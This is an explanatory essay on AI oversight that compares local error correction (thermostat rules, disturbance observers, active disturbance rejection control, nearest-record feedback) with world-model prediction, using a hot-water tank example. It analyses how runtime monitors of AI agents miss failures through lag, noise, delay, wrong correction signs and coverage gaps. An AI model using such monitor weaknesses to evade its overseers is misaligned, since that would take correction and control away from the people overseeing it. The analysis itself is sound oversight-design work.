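# Local Error Estimation and Global World Models as Bases for AI Oversight

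## Two bases for oversight: measured error and predicted outcome

AI oversight is the practice of checking what an AI system does while it runs and stepping in when it goes wrong. The overseer is the person, program or AI model that does the checking and can block, correct or stop the system. In *local error estimation*, the overseer measures how far the system has currently strayed from where it should be, which requires no model of the whole system. An overseer can instead use a *world model*, which predicts how the system and its surroundings will change after any action in the model's scope. The overseer can then judge an action by its predicted outcome before anything has gone wrong.

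Control engineers used both measured error and predicted outcomes long before AI existed. The choice between them matters more for AI systems that keep learning after release. The blog post *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) argues that keeping such systems aligned with human intentions should be treated as ongoing feedback control rather than a single fixed round of training ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself).

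### One tank, two overseers

Take a hot-water tank in an apartment building, with a program that sets the heater so as to keep the bill low. Tank, heater and program together are the *system*. Its *state* $s_t$ is everything at time $t$ that bears on what happens next: the water's temperature, the weather, how many tenants are about to shower. The *action* $a_t$ is the heater setting that the program proposes every 15 minutes. The *observation* $o_t$ is what the instruments show, here a single thermometer reading. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the general case, for a fixed environment, as

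$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

The next state depends on the present state $s_t$ and the action, with some randomness. Because the observation may reveal only part of the state, an overseer decides from the history $h_t$ of past observations and actions, not from $s_t$.

The target temperature is 60 °C, and tenants complain when the water falls below 50 °C. Each kilowatt-hour of heat added or removed changes the water temperature by 2 °C. The heater delivers 6 kilowatts, and the morning showers remove heat at 18 kilowatts from 7:00 to 7:45. This example leaves out heat lost through the tank's walls. One overseer has a thermometer and a rule to override the program and heat at full power whenever the reading drops below 60 °C. At 6:00 the program proposes to leave the heater off. The reading is 60 °C, so the overseer allows this. When the showers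 start at 7:00, the heater comes on at once, but the water still cools by 24 °C per hour. It drops to 50 °C at 7:25 and 42 °C at 7:45.

The other overseer has a simulation of the whole building, including the tenants' habits. At 6:00 it simulates the proposal, predicts that the tank will be cold by breakfast, and overrides the program an hour before the first shower. The water reaches 72 degrees at 7:00 and ends at 54.

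Then a pipe cracks, and the tank loses 4 kilowatts of heat. The simulation doesn't include cracked pipes, so without thermometer readings it keeps forecasting 60 degrees while the tank cools. The thermometer rule doesn't require anyone to have anticipated cracked pipes. It turns the heater on at the first small drop, and the heater's 6 kilowatts are enough to hold the temperature.

W. Ross Ashby described a limit of regulating by measured error in his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. If someone approaches a water bath with a cold flask, the thermostat cannot respond until the water cools. A mouse that reaches its hole before the cat strikes has responded to the threat instead of the injury. Ashby also showed that regulation by error can never be perfect. The regulator gets information about a disturbance only through the error that the disturbance causes, so the better it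 holds the temperature, the less information it gets. He thought this mattered little where harm comes in degrees, since small errors then supply the information needed to prevent large ones. It matters a lot where the first error is already a disaster, as when a program deletes the only copy of a file.

In symbols, with $o^*$ for the expected reading and $c$ for a tolerance, the simplest local overseer steps in when

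$$|o_t - o^*| > c,$$

while an overseer with a world model steps in when

$$\hat{P}\big(s_{t+k} \text{ is unacceptable for some } k \le H \mid h_t, a_t\big) > \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the model's probability, given some assumption about the actions that follow $a_t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the risk the overseer tolerates. $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps ahead that a prediction or guarantee covers. There are seven 15-minute steps from 6:00 to 7:45. A simulation with a horizon of four would have stopped at 7:00, with the water still at 60, and the overseer would have approved the proposal.

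The quantity $o_t - o^*$ is a *residual*, the difference between what the overseer observes and what it expected or predicted. The International Federation of Automatic Control's glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, restricts the word to values computed from model equations. World models have residuals too. *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures the distance between the internal state that a learned model predicted and the one inferred from the latest observation, and makes a safety filter stricter as that distance grows. An overseer can therefore use measured error to check a world model's predictions.

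IFAC also distinguishes monitoring, which records and indicates anomalies, from supervision, which also acts to keep the plant running. A *runtime monitor* is a program that follows a deployed system and raises an alarm when some condition holds. It becomes part of an overseer once a person or program can act on the alarm.

### Three distinctions

A thermometer and a simulation differ in the range of states they cover (local or global), when they get their numbers (online during operation, or beforehand), and whether those numbers describe the present or a forecast. Because these differences occur together, it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another.

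Range first. Fliess and Join (2013), in *Model-free control*, replace the unknown full model of a plant with what they call an ultra-local one, in its simplest form

$$\dot{y} = F + \alpha u.$$

For the tank, $y$ is the temperature, $u$ is the heater setting and $\alpha$ is a constant that the engineer picks by trial and error. $F$ combines everything else, including the effects of tenants and cracked pipes. The method is like drawing a curve on a screen with short straight segments, which doesn't require the curve's equation. *Sterile mosquito release via intelligent proportional controllers* (2026) notes that the same equation holds only in a small neighbourhood of the current operating point, so $F$ must be re-estimated continually.

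Compare the simplest model of a house in Raisch, Germann and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control*:

$$\frac{dT_{in}}{dt} = \frac{T_{out} - T_{in}}{R\,C} + \frac{A}{C}\,Q_{solar} + \frac{1}{C}\,Q_{heat}.$$

The indoor temperature $T_{in}$ changes with sunshine, the heating and heat leaking through the walls. The model describes the house by its insulation $R$, heat capacity $C$ and effective window area $A$. The same three values are meant to work on both mild and freezing days, which makes the model global for that house.

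A global model can be updated while in use. Raisch and colleagues suggest re-tuning their estimates as new data come in, and they cite an earlier experiment in a real building where a linear model, updated daily, controlled the heating better than a neural network that predicted more accurately. A house equation with freshly estimated $R$, $C$ and $A$ is both global and online, although one may doubt how global a model is if it needs a new fit every day. Conversely, most thermostats are local but run for years on settings an installer chose once.

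Prediction does not require a global model either. If the tank's temperature is falling by 0.4 degrees a minute, it will be about 2 degrees lower in five minutes. Many industrial controllers contain this one-step extrapolation,

$$e(t+\tau) \approx e(t) + \tau\,\dot{e}(t),$$

where $e$ is the error and $\tau$ a short time ahead. It is a forecast, and it is entirely local. It would sharpen the response at 7:01 and do nothing at 6:00, when the slope is zero.

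Prediction can also be fast. *SafetyDrift* (2026) presents a runtime monitor for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, for example by running commands. The monitor sorts each proposed action into a coarse safety state, then uses a table learned beforehand to look up the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps. The whole check reportedly takes under 0.001 milliseconds, but this can only be true of the 85% of steps that fixed rules classify, because the rest go to a language model. Even so, looking up a forecast takes far less computation than asking a language model to judge every current action.

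### How complete a world model has to be

Zhu uses "world model" for any learned representation that captures some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics; it need not capture all of them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to build an internal state from the history and use that state and an action to predict what follows, for one step or many. The paper distinguishes world models from digital twins, which stay synchronised with one particular physical asset, and from simulators, which may rest on hand-written physics and provide a complete environment to run things in. The building simulation in the tank example could be a world model, a digital twin and a simulator at once.

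A world model can be more or less complete, and whether it is complete enough depends on its purpose. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can hold enough information for its task but too little for safety, because two histories may lead to the same predicted reward yet differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, a simulation built to forecast heating bills can do so without representing the pressure valve. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) concludes that safety claims drawn from a world model depend on its assumptions about dynamics, state estimation, uncertainty and operating conditions, and that someone has to monitor those assumptions while the system runs.

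Raisch and colleagues tested several heating controllers on eight simulated houses in winter and scored each on discomfort, energy use and abrupt switching, with lower scores being better. A simple thermometer rule, which responds to the present error and the error accumulated so far, averaged 264.88. The best model-based controller averaged 176.51, a third less, and scored better than the thermometer rule in every house. Some of that gap arose because the model-based controllers minimised the same score that was used to rank them.

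A third controller used a neural network with no physics in it. In the simulated houses, the network predicted temperatures best. With 12 days of training data, its typical error over 24 hours was 0.32 degrees, against 0.92 for the model behind the winning controller. Surprisingly, when used for control it averaged 5,502.63, about twenty times worse than the thermometer. Raisch and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation. That seems to me a general warning for oversight too, because a planner or a system under oversight can propose actions unlike any in the training data, and a model's average accuracy on ordinary days is little evidence of how well it predicts the effects of such actions.

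### What local correction takes for granted

A rule that works without a model of the whole system still depends on assumptions. The thermometer rule needs a reference value, and nothing in the tank supplies it. Ashby insisted that the goal comes from outside, as a cat must keep dry and a fish wet, and that regulation can begin only once the goal is settled. A simulation also needs a reference value, since a forecast of 42 degrees is cause for alarm only if somebody has decided on a minimum, such as 50.

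It also needs a sensor that measures what matters. Hot water rises, so a thermometer near the top of the tank can read 60 while the lower half is cold.

Oversight based on measured error also requires knowing which way a correction pushes. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2025) starts from the simple linear case $\dot{x} = ax + bu$, where $x$ is the deviation, $u$ is the correction, and the sign of $b$ is the *control direction*. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the correction $u = -kx$, with $k > 0$, makes the deviation shrink as $e^{-kt}$. With the wrong sign, $u = kx$ makes it grow as $e^{kt}$. The same thing happens if a plumber swaps the hot and cold valves, because the colder the water gets, the more cold water the rule lets in.

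The mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed in 1983 that a controller can stabilise such a system even when the sign is unknown. The controller's gain swings between positive and negative, and the swings widen as the squared deviation accumulates, until the correction takes effect. But the controller may push hard in the wrong direction for some of that time, which is acceptable only for some tanks. Berger and colleagues also construct a nonlinear system that settles under either sign, though they concede that the example could be called artificial.

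### Four questions for comparing them

To use the thermometer, the overseer needs a target, a sensor and the direction of correction in advance. The simulation requires prior knowledge of the building, the weather and the tenants, or enough data to learn about them.

The two strategies can be compared by which failures they detect and how often they raise false alarms. The thermometer detects the cracked pipe but misses the coming showers until they start. The simulation predicts the showers but misses the pipe, and on a public holiday it needlessly heats the tank for tenants who are away. Monitors also fail in ways that have little to do with either strategy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists gaps in coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, outages and too many alerts.

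An alarm must leave enough time to act, however soon it follows the start of a deviation. To keep the tank above 50 degrees through the showers, the heater has to start by 6:20. The thermometer rule responds without delay at 7:00, but that is 40 minutes too late. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, finds that predictive monitors warn earlier, but only to the extent that their models are accurate and fast enough. It recommends judging monitors by missed failures, false alarms, lead time and the burden of intervening, instead of by detection accuracy alone.

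Measuring error in ten tanks takes ten thermometers and ten copies of the rule, as long as the tanks do not affect one another. A simulation that tabulates every combination of ten temperature levels in ten connected tanks must cover $10^{10}$ states. Looking ahead multiplies the work again, because three heater settings over seven steps give 2,187 possible schedules for a single tank. Known structure can greatly reduce these numbers, though for a house this requires knowing the physics beforehand. The house equation has three parameters, and a version that tracks the walls' temperature separately has five. Raisch and colleagues could re-plan the heating with the larger version in 0.064 seconds.

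## Disturbance observers: correcting what has not been modelled

If the power of the hot-water tank's heater is adjustable, the thermometer rule can be refined to set it in proportion to the error, say 1 kilowatt for each degree below 60 °C. When the pipe cracks and the tank starts losing 4 kilowatts, the temperature falls to 56 °C, where the heater also delivers 4 kilowatts, and stays there. The error cannot return to zero, because at zero error the heater would be off.

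*Active disturbance rejection control* removes this leftover error by estimating the loss itself. The control theorist Jingqing Han proposed it in the 1990s for systems whose behaviour is partly unknown. *Scaling and Bandwidth-Parameterization Based Controller Tuning* (Gao, 2003) reduced controller tuning to a single variable, the bandwidth, and the linear version of Han's method now uses that idea. Han's method is a good test of how far correction by measured error can go, because it needs very little modelling and simple formulas describe its weaknesses.

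### Estimating the loss

Write the tank's temperature as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f + b\,u.$$

Here $y$ is the temperature, $u$ is the heater's power in kilowatts, and $b$ is 2 °C per kilowatt-hour. No instrument measures $f$, the *total disturbance*, which is the combined effect of everything acting on the system that the nominal model leaves out. The cracked pipe contributes −8 °C per hour to $f$, and the morning showers contribute −36 °C per hour.

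Control engineers use the word *observer* for an algorithm that works out unmeasured quantities from measured ones. (It is not the same thing as an overseer, though an overseer can run one.) The *extended state observer* keeps two running estimates, $z_1$ for the temperature and $z_2$ for the total disturbance:

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = z_2 + b_0 u + 2w\,(y - z_1), \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = w^2\,(y - z_1).$$

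The constant $b_0$ is the engineer's estimate of $b$, and the bandwidth $w$ sets how fast the estimates follow the readings. The first equation predicts the temperature's change from the estimated disturbance and the heater's effect, and its last term moves the prediction towards the thermometer's reading. The difference $y - z_1$ is a residual. If the readings stay below the prediction, something not yet included in $z_2$ is cooling the tank, and the second equation lowers $z_2$ until the residual disappears.

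The control law then uses both estimates:

$$u = \frac{k\,(r - z_1) - z_2}{b_0}.$$

The term $k(r - z_1)$ sets a warming rate proportional to the gap between the target $r$ and the estimated temperature $z_1$. Subtracting $z_2$ adds enough warming to cancel the estimated disturbance, and dividing by $b_0$ converts degrees per hour into kilowatts. When the estimates are accurate, substituting this law into the tank's equation gives $dy/dt \approx k(r - y)$, so the water approaches 60 °C at a rate the engineer chose, whatever $f$ is.

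With $k = 2$ and $w = 10$ per hour, the cracked pipe cools the water to 58.9 °C after 17 minutes, and then the temperature climbs back to 60 °C. With $w = 50$ per hour, it never falls below 59.7 °C. The engineer did not need to consider the pipes when setting the three constants.

The observer does not help with the showers, because the heater is too weak. With $w = 50$, the observer's estimate reaches 96% of their effect after six minutes, and the control law then calls for about 18 kilowatts from a heater that can deliver 6. The water ends near 42 °C, no better than under the thermometer rule. *Input-Constrained Active Disturbance Rejection Control for AUVs* (Le, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a stability proof for an underwater vehicle on the explicit condition that the force needed to cancel the estimated disturbance stays below what the thrusters can deliver, with some margin.

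### Lag and noise

How good is $z_2$? Let $e_1 = y - z_1$ and $e_2 = f - z_2$ be the two estimation errors, and suppose $b_0 = b$. Subtracting the observer's equations from the tank's makes the heater drop out:

$$\dot e_1 = e_2 - 2w\,e_1, \qquad \dot e_2 = \dot f - w^2 e_1.$$

Now let $f$ change at a steady rate $c$. The errors settle to constant values, so both left-hand sides become zero. The second equation gives $e_1 = c/w^2$, and the first then gives

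$$e_2 = 2w\,e_1 = \frac{2c}{w}.$$

The estimate therefore trails the true disturbance by $2c/w$, which means it equals the value $f$ had $2/w$ earlier. For $w = 10$ per hour, this delay is 12 minutes.

A larger $w$ shortens the lag but amplifies sensor noise. Suppose the thermometer reads $y + n$, where $n$ is noise. Writing $s$ for differentiation with respect to time, the two observer equations combine into

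$$z_2 = \frac{w^2 s}{(s+w)^2}\,n$$

for the part of $z_2$ that comes from noise alone. If the noise is a ripple of frequency $\omega$ (in radians per hour), replacing $s$ with $i\omega$ shows that the observer multiplies its amplitude by

$$A(\omega) = \frac{w^2\,\omega}{\omega^2 + w^2} \;\le\; \frac{w}{2}.$$

The bound holds because $\omega^2 + w^2$ is at least $2\omega w$, with equality when $\omega = w$, so the peak amplification is $w/2$. Slow ripples do little harm because their slope is small, and the observer smooths out fast ones.

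Moving $w$ from 10 to 50 cuts the lag fivefold and raises the peak noise gain fivefold. In the tank:

| | $w = 10$ per hour | $w = 50$ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the estimate when $f$ changes steadily | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Error for a leak that grows by 1 kW every hour | 0.2 kW | 0.04 kW |
| Peak noise gain | 5 per hour | 25 per hour |
| Heater swing from a 0.1 °C ripple at the worst frequency | ±0.25 kW | ±1.25 kW |

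The trade-off is worse than one for one when noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, because the typical error in $z_2$ then grows as $w^{3/2}$. The error is about eleven times larger at $w = 50$ than at $w = 10$.

Gao recommends raising the bandwidth as far as the physical constraints allow. Herbst (2019), in *A Simulative Study on Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC)*, gives a rule of thumb that the observer should be three to ten times faster than the control loop, so $w$ should lie between $3k$ and $10k$. By that rule, $w = 10$ is sensible for the tank and $w = 50$ is too high.

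The same trade-off applies when an overseer only watches. A runtime monitor could compute $z_2$ from the heater commands and thermometer readings, and raise an alarm when its size passes 4 °C per hour. It would then detect the cracked pipe after about 10 minutes with $w = 10$ and 2 minutes with $w = 50$. A sensor ripple would have to reach 0.8 °C to set off the alarm by itself with $w = 10$, but only 0.16 °C with $w = 50$.

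But this monitor would also raise the alarm every morning at seven, when people shower. The estimate combines the heat lost to showers and to cracked pipes in one number. Fliess and Join consider it an advantage of their own related method that nobody has to distinguish between such causes. This is an advantage for correction, since the right response to 4 kilowatts of lost heat is 4 kilowatts of heating, whatever the cause. The estimate is much less useful to an overseer who must decide whether anything is *wrong*.

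### What the method takes for granted

The observer's second equation has no term for how $f$ changes by itself. *Linear Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2025), a textbook chapter, points out that leaving this term out amounts to treating the disturbance as constant, and that the method copes with a changing one only if the observer and controller are fast enough. For a disturbance that swings back and forth at frequency $\omega$, "fast enough" has a precise meaning. The part that remains after subtracting the estimate, as a fraction of the original, is

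$$\frac{|f - z_2|}{|f|} = \frac{\omega\sqrt{\omega^2 + 4w^2}}{\omega^2 + w^2}.$$

When the disturbance's frequency $\omega$ is a tenth of the bandwidth $w$, subtracting the estimate leaves a fifth of the disturbance. Once $\omega$ exceeds $w/\sqrt{2}$, subtracting the estimate makes the disturbance larger. With $w = 10$, this means any rise and fall in the tenants' demand with a period shorter than about 53 minutes.

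The engineer also has to know the system's *order*, which is one for the tank because the heater acts directly on the slope of the temperature. If the heater first warmed a heavy metal coil, and the coil then warmed the water, the order would be two and the observer would need a third estimate. When Herbst simulated a first-order controller on a process with a second delay of this kind, up to a tenth as long as the main one, oscillations began to appear and the controller's advantage over a conventional one shrank. Fliess and Join found that a first-order approximation worked well on a simulated second-order system with friction, but performed much worse once they removed the friction.

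Some systems first respond in the wrong direction. An aircraft, for example, may dip slightly before it climbs when the pilot pulls up. *Generalized-Extended-State-Observer and Equivalent-Input-Disturbance Methods for Active Disturbance Rejection* (She, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2023) notes that the standard extended state observer does not cover linear systems of this type. It also warns of *peaking*, a brief and very large error in the estimates. Suppose the tank's observer restarts with $z_1 = 55$ while the water is at 60. With $w = 50$, the estimate $z_2$ rises to 92 °C per hour within about a minute, as if a 46-kilowatt heat source had appeared in the tank, and the control law shuts the heater off. With $w = 10$, the false peak is 18 °C per hour. *Comparison of the DOB Based Control, A Special Kind of PID Control* (Xue and Huang, 2011) avoids the effect by applying no control for a short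 initial period, which is acceptable for a tank but less so for a system that is already in trouble.

Patelski (2023), in *The Problem of the Modeling Uncertainties*, a doctoral thesis on robots and telescope mounts, observes that real systems often violate the method's assumptions about the form of the uncertainty. For example, a disturbance may enter where the actuator cannot directly counteract it. Le and colleagues add that the usual stability proofs assume the control commands are limited in size and rate of change, although noise and unknown disturbances can make both large. They enforce these limits by capping each command and then smoothing it. Their guarantee requires the observer to be faster than the smoothing filter, and the filter to be faster than the vehicle.

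Finally, the method needs a value for $b$. At the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams, an American accelerator laboratory, the method controls the amplitude and phase of the field in superconducting cavities. *The Ponderomotive Effects of Narrow-band, Superconducting Resonators in Open and Closed Loop* (2026) reports that $b_0$ is the cavity's electrical half-bandwidth, which is a physical property. Few things outside engineering have such a number, and it is far from obvious what $b$ would be when correcting an AI's values.

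### A wrong sign and a late reading

What happens if $b_0$ is wrong? Let $g = b/b_0$ be the ratio of the true value to the assumed one. Combining the tank's equation with the observer and the control law gives three linear differential equations, whose solutions consist of terms $e^{st}$, where $s$ is a root of

$$s^3 + (k + 2w)\,s^2 + g\,(w^2 + 2wk)\,s + g\,k\,w^2 = 0.$$

The deviations die out only if every root has a negative real part. For $g = 1$ the left-hand side factors into $(s + k)(s + w)^2$, so the roots are $-k$, $-w$ and $-w$. Any constant positive $g$ keeps this loop stable, as long as the sensor and heater respond instantly.

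If $g$ is negative, the left-hand side is negative at $s = 0$ and positive for large $s$, so it has a positive root. The corresponding term in the solution grows without limit, whatever the values of $k$ and $w$.

With the plumber's swapped valves, the temperature falls when the observer's first equation predicts a rise, so $z_2$ becomes more negative and the control law increases the "heat". If the swap reverses the effect exactly ($g = -1$), the deviation doubles every 7 minutes with $w = 10$, and in under 2 minutes with the better observer, $w = 50$.

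The size of $b$ matters much less than its sign. Xue and Huang prove stability for a broad class of nonlinear systems in which $b$ may vary with the state and over time. For a first-order system with the observer above, their condition is

$$\left|\frac{b - b_0}{b_0}\right| < 1,$$

so $b$ must lie between zero and twice the assumed value, and the observer must be fast enough. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Herbst's simulations the controller still worked when the true $b$ was ten times $b_0$.

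A late measurement does damage even when everything else is right. If the thermometer's readings arrive with a delay $\tau$, the last two terms of the equation (with $g = 1$) pick up a factor $e^{-s\tau}$:

$$s^3 + (k + 2w)\,s^2 + e^{-s\tau}\big[(w^2 + 2wk)\,s + k\,w^2\big] = 0.$$

By the time a correction reaches the water, the error it was meant to fix has partly gone, and the heater keeps pushing the temperature in a direction that is no longer needed. With $w = 10$ and $k = 2$, the tank tolerates a delay of about 10 minutes. Beyond that, the temperature swings roughly once an hour, and each swing is larger than the last until the heater alternates between off and full power. With $w = 50$, the limit is just under 3 minutes. So the faster observer amplifies noise and also needs fresher data, which matters when the measurements come from a person who reads the logs once a day.

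Herbst partly remedied this by delaying the control commands sent to his observer as well, so that it compared old readings with equally old commands. This reduced the oscillations in the controller's output, even when the assumed delay did not match the real one. It requires knowing roughly how long the delay is, which is a small piece of a model. Infrequent readings have a similar effect to late ones. In simulations of a loop designed to settle in one second, oscillations grew as Herbst lengthened the sampling interval from 0.01 to 0.2 seconds. For some classes of sampled systems, theorists have worked out exactly how much unknown behaviour any feedback law can handle.

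### Two close relatives

The older *disturbance observer* starts from a nominal model of the system and runs it backwards. From the measured output it computes the input that would have produced it, subtracts the input that the controller really applied, and smooths the difference:

$$\hat d = Q(s)\,\big(P_n^{-1}(s)\,y - u\big),$$

where $P_n$ is the nominal model and $Q$ a smoothing filter. She and colleagues note that the need for an inverse model narrows the method's range of application. In exchange, the designer can put whatever is known about the system into $P_n$, and the estimate then has to cover only the rest.

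The two methods are closer than their names suggest. The extended state observer's estimate can be written as

$$z_2 = \frac{w^2}{(s+w)^2}\,\big(s\,y - b_0 u\big),$$

which is the measured slope of the temperature, minus the slope that the heater should have produced, smoothed. That is a disturbance observer whose nominal model is $b_0/s$, a tank that does nothing except accumulate heat. Xue and Huang make the same comparison for systems of any order, with all the states measurable, and find that the methods differ only in their filters.

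Herbst reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He shows that linear active disturbance rejection control has the same structure and gains as a standard model-based design for a pure accumulator with a constant disturbance. So the method does contain a model, though a very small one, which the engineer uses on purpose even when it is clearly wrong.

Fliess and Join's model-free control estimates the $F$ of their ultra-local model, $\dot y = F + \alpha u$, without an observer. They treat $F$ as constant over a short window of length $L$ and compute it directly from the recent past:

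$$\hat F = -\frac{6}{L^3}\int_0^L \Big[(L - 2\sigma)\,y(t - L + \sigma) + \alpha\,\sigma(L - \sigma)\,u(t - L + \sigma)\Big]\,d\sigma.$$

The first part compares readings from the later half of the window with those from the earlier half, which gives a smoothed slope. The second part subtracts what the commands contributed. The controller then cancels $\hat F$ and adds a correction proportional to the tracking error $e$, with gain $K_P$. *Model-Free Control as a Service in the Industrial Internet of Things* (2020) derives the resulting equation, $\dot e + K_P e = F - \hat F$, in which only the error in the estimate still disturbs the system.

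Fliess and Join see only a "remote analogy" between their work and Han's, whose method assumes that the system's order is finite and known. Users of Fliess and Join's method also choose an order, almost always 1. The method also trades lag against noise through the length $L$ of its estimation window. If $F$ changes at a steady rate $c$, the estimate lags by $cL/2$, so a window of length $4/w$ lags exactly as much as an observer with bandwidth $w$. At that length, the window's peak noise gain is about $0.65w$, somewhat worse than the observer's $0.5w$.

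### Tests, including one that a model wins

Herbst tuned one controller for a simulated first-order process and kept its settings fixed while he changed the process. The design called for settling in one second, with $k = 4$ and $w = 40$ per second. He varied the process's gain and its time constant, which measures how slowly the process responds, each from a tenth of its nominal value to ten times that value. The response stayed close to the design in nearly every case, and almost all the large overshoots occurred when the time constant was five or ten times its nominal value.

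A conventional controller, which acted on the present and accumulated error and was designed for the same settling time, gave responses that varied about as much as the process did. It also recovered much more slowly from a sudden disturbance, though Herbst concedes that more aggressive tuning and an extra filter would have removed this difference. These runs had no sensor noise and no limit on the actuator. When he capped the control signal at 5, the process could no longer reach its target once its gain had fallen to a fifth of the nominal value or less, the same problem the tank had with the showers. Herbst also accepts that a controller built around a precise model may perform better.

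*Physics-Informed and Data-Driven Composite Disturbance Separation and Predictive Control* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a gimbal system that keeps a drone's camera pointed at a target while the propellers shake it. The vibration is fast, which is a problem for an observer that treats disturbances as constant, but it is also regular, so a model can forecast it.

The team used *model predictive control*, in which a controller uses a model to find the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, applies the first and then plans again. Their version also estimates the vibration's frequency during flight and includes the forecast vibration in the planning. In indoor hovering tests, the typical pointing error was 0.770° in yaw (side to side), 25.1% less than with linear active disturbance rejection control, and 0.350° in pitch (up and down), 45.9% less.

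The comparison covers only one platform and comes from the designers of the winning controller. Still, the result is in the direction we would expect from the lag formula. The vibration has a pattern, which a single lumped estimate does not use.

The winning controller also has a linear disturbance observer, which estimates friction, gravity and all other non-periodic disturbances. A small neural network forecasts how this estimate will change during the delay before a command takes effect. Lu and colleagues keep this second estimate out of the planning model and subtract it afterwards. If the planner projected it over the whole horizon, its errors would enter the optimisation and, combined with an unmodelled lag, could drive the motors to their limits.

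*Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025), a laboratory comparison of controllers for four connected water tanks, also favoured prediction. Two predictive controllers held the water levels better than conventional feedback and moved the pumps less abruptly. The one with the more detailed, nonlinear model did about as well as the one with a linear approximation. None of the controllers was of Han's type, so the result counts more against ordinary feedback than against disturbance estimation.

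*Model Predictive Control with Reference Learning* (2025) tested the combination on a soft robotic actuator for reproducing the pressure waves inside a skull. It compared a conventional feedback controller, a predictive controller, and the same predictive controller with a disturbance observer. The conventional controller had cautious settings, so its results are not very informative. Without the observer, the predictive controller missed the target by a constant offset wherever the desired pressure was flat, much as the proportional rule left the cracked tank at 56 °C. Adding the observer improved the tracking.

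## How much unknown behaviour local correction can absorb

Noise and delay limit how fast an engineer can make a disturbance observer, but a better method of correcting errors might handle more unknown behaviour. In *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, Xie and Guo (2000) found a number, for one simple class of systems, that separates the unknown behaviour feedback can keep within bounds from the unknown behaviour that no feedback law can.

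### The problem

The system moves in steps:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + u_t + w_{t+1}.$$

The state $x_t$ is a single number and $u_t$ is the correction. The disturbance $w_{t+1}$ (no longer the observer's bandwidth) can take any value up to some bound $W$. The function $f$ gives the next state without corrections or disturbances. It never changes, but the overseer knows neither $f$ nor $W$.

A *feedback law* is any rule that computes $u_t$ from the states observed so far. It may be nonlinear, change over time and use unlimited memory. It succeeds if the states and corrections stay bounded for every $f$ in the class, every starting point and every bounded disturbance.

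If $f$ could be any function at all, its value at one state would reveal nothing about its value at another. Xie and Guo therefore limit how steep it can be:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y| + c.$$

If two states are 10 apart, the next states are at most $10L + c$ apart. The constant $c$ can be any finite number, which allows $f$ to jump. The *generalized Lipschitz constant* of $f$ is, in effect, the smallest $L$ for which some $c$ works. Small-scale behaviour does not affect it. A function that jumps erratically between −100 and 100 has a generalized Lipschitz constant of 0, and $2x + 1$ has one of 2. There is no finite one for $x^2$, because it keeps getting steeper.

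If $L$ is below 1, the system stays bounded without any correction. Feedback is needed only from $L = 1$ upwards.

### The nearest record and the middle of the range

After seeing $x_{t+1}$, the overseer can subtract its own correction and obtain the system's response to $x_t$, which is $z_t = x_{t+1} - u_t = f(x_t) + w_{t+1}$. Xie and Guo's law stores these responses. At a new state $x_t$, it finds the closest earlier state $x_i$ and uses the response recorded there as an estimate of $f(x_t)$:

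$$u_t = -z_i + \frac{m_t + M_t}{2}.$$

Here $m_t$ and $M_t$ are the smallest and largest states so far. The first term cancels the estimated response, and the second sends the system to the middle of the range it has visited. Xie and Guo choose the middle because the estimate is more reliable when the nearest record is closer, so the next state should land near earlier ones. If the nearest record is a distance $\delta_t$ away, the next state misses the midpoint by at most $L\delta_t + c + 2W$.

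Once a record is close enough, the full law replaces the midpoint with any target the engineer chooses. In the long run $\delta_t$ shrinks to zero, leaving an error of at most $c + 2W$.

A disturbance observer estimates $f$ from its value a moment ago. The nearest-record law instead uses the value at the most similar past state, however long ago the system was there. It is still a local method, since it has no information about states far from those the system has visited.

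Yao (2026), in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records*, works through the case $f(x) = Lx + 1$, starting from $x_0 = 0$ with no disturbance and no first correction. The first step leads to $x_1 = 1$. As long as the states keep rising, the nearest record is always the previous state, and the visited range runs from 0 to $x_t$. The law then gives

$$x_{t+1} = (Lx_t + 1) - (Lx_{t-1} + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}x_t = \left(L + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)x_t - L\,x_{t-1}.$$

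For $L = 2$ the states are 1, 2.5, 4.25, 5.625 and then 5.5625. The state has now started to fall, so the system has records on both sides of it and its estimates improve. From step 19 on, the state stays at 2.8125, exactly the middle of the range. Without corrections it would have passed a million by step 20.

For $L = 3$ the states are 1, 3.5, 9.25, 21.875 and 48.8125. The exact solution is $x_t = 2\,(2^t - 1.5^t)$, so the state more than doubles at every step. The distance to the nearest record grows just as fast, and the estimates never become accurate enough to stop the growth.

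To find where the change happens, try $x_t = r^t$ in the recursion. This gives

$$r^2 - \left(L + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) r + L = 0, \qquad \text{with discriminant } L^2 - 3L + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

When the discriminant is negative, the roots are complex and the solution oscillates, so the states must come down at some point. When it is zero or positive and $L$ is above 1, both roots are real and larger than 1, and the states rise forever. The discriminant reaches zero at

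$$L = \tfrac{3}{2} + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.914.$$

(It is also zero at about 0.086, but there the system needs no correction.) Below 2.914 the states always turn back, though they can climb a very long way first:

| $L$ | Highest state | Step at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.625 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 42 | 8 |
| 2.8 | about 6,700 | 17 |
| 2.9 | about 900 billion | 52 |
| 3 | no limit | never |

### Why no other law does better

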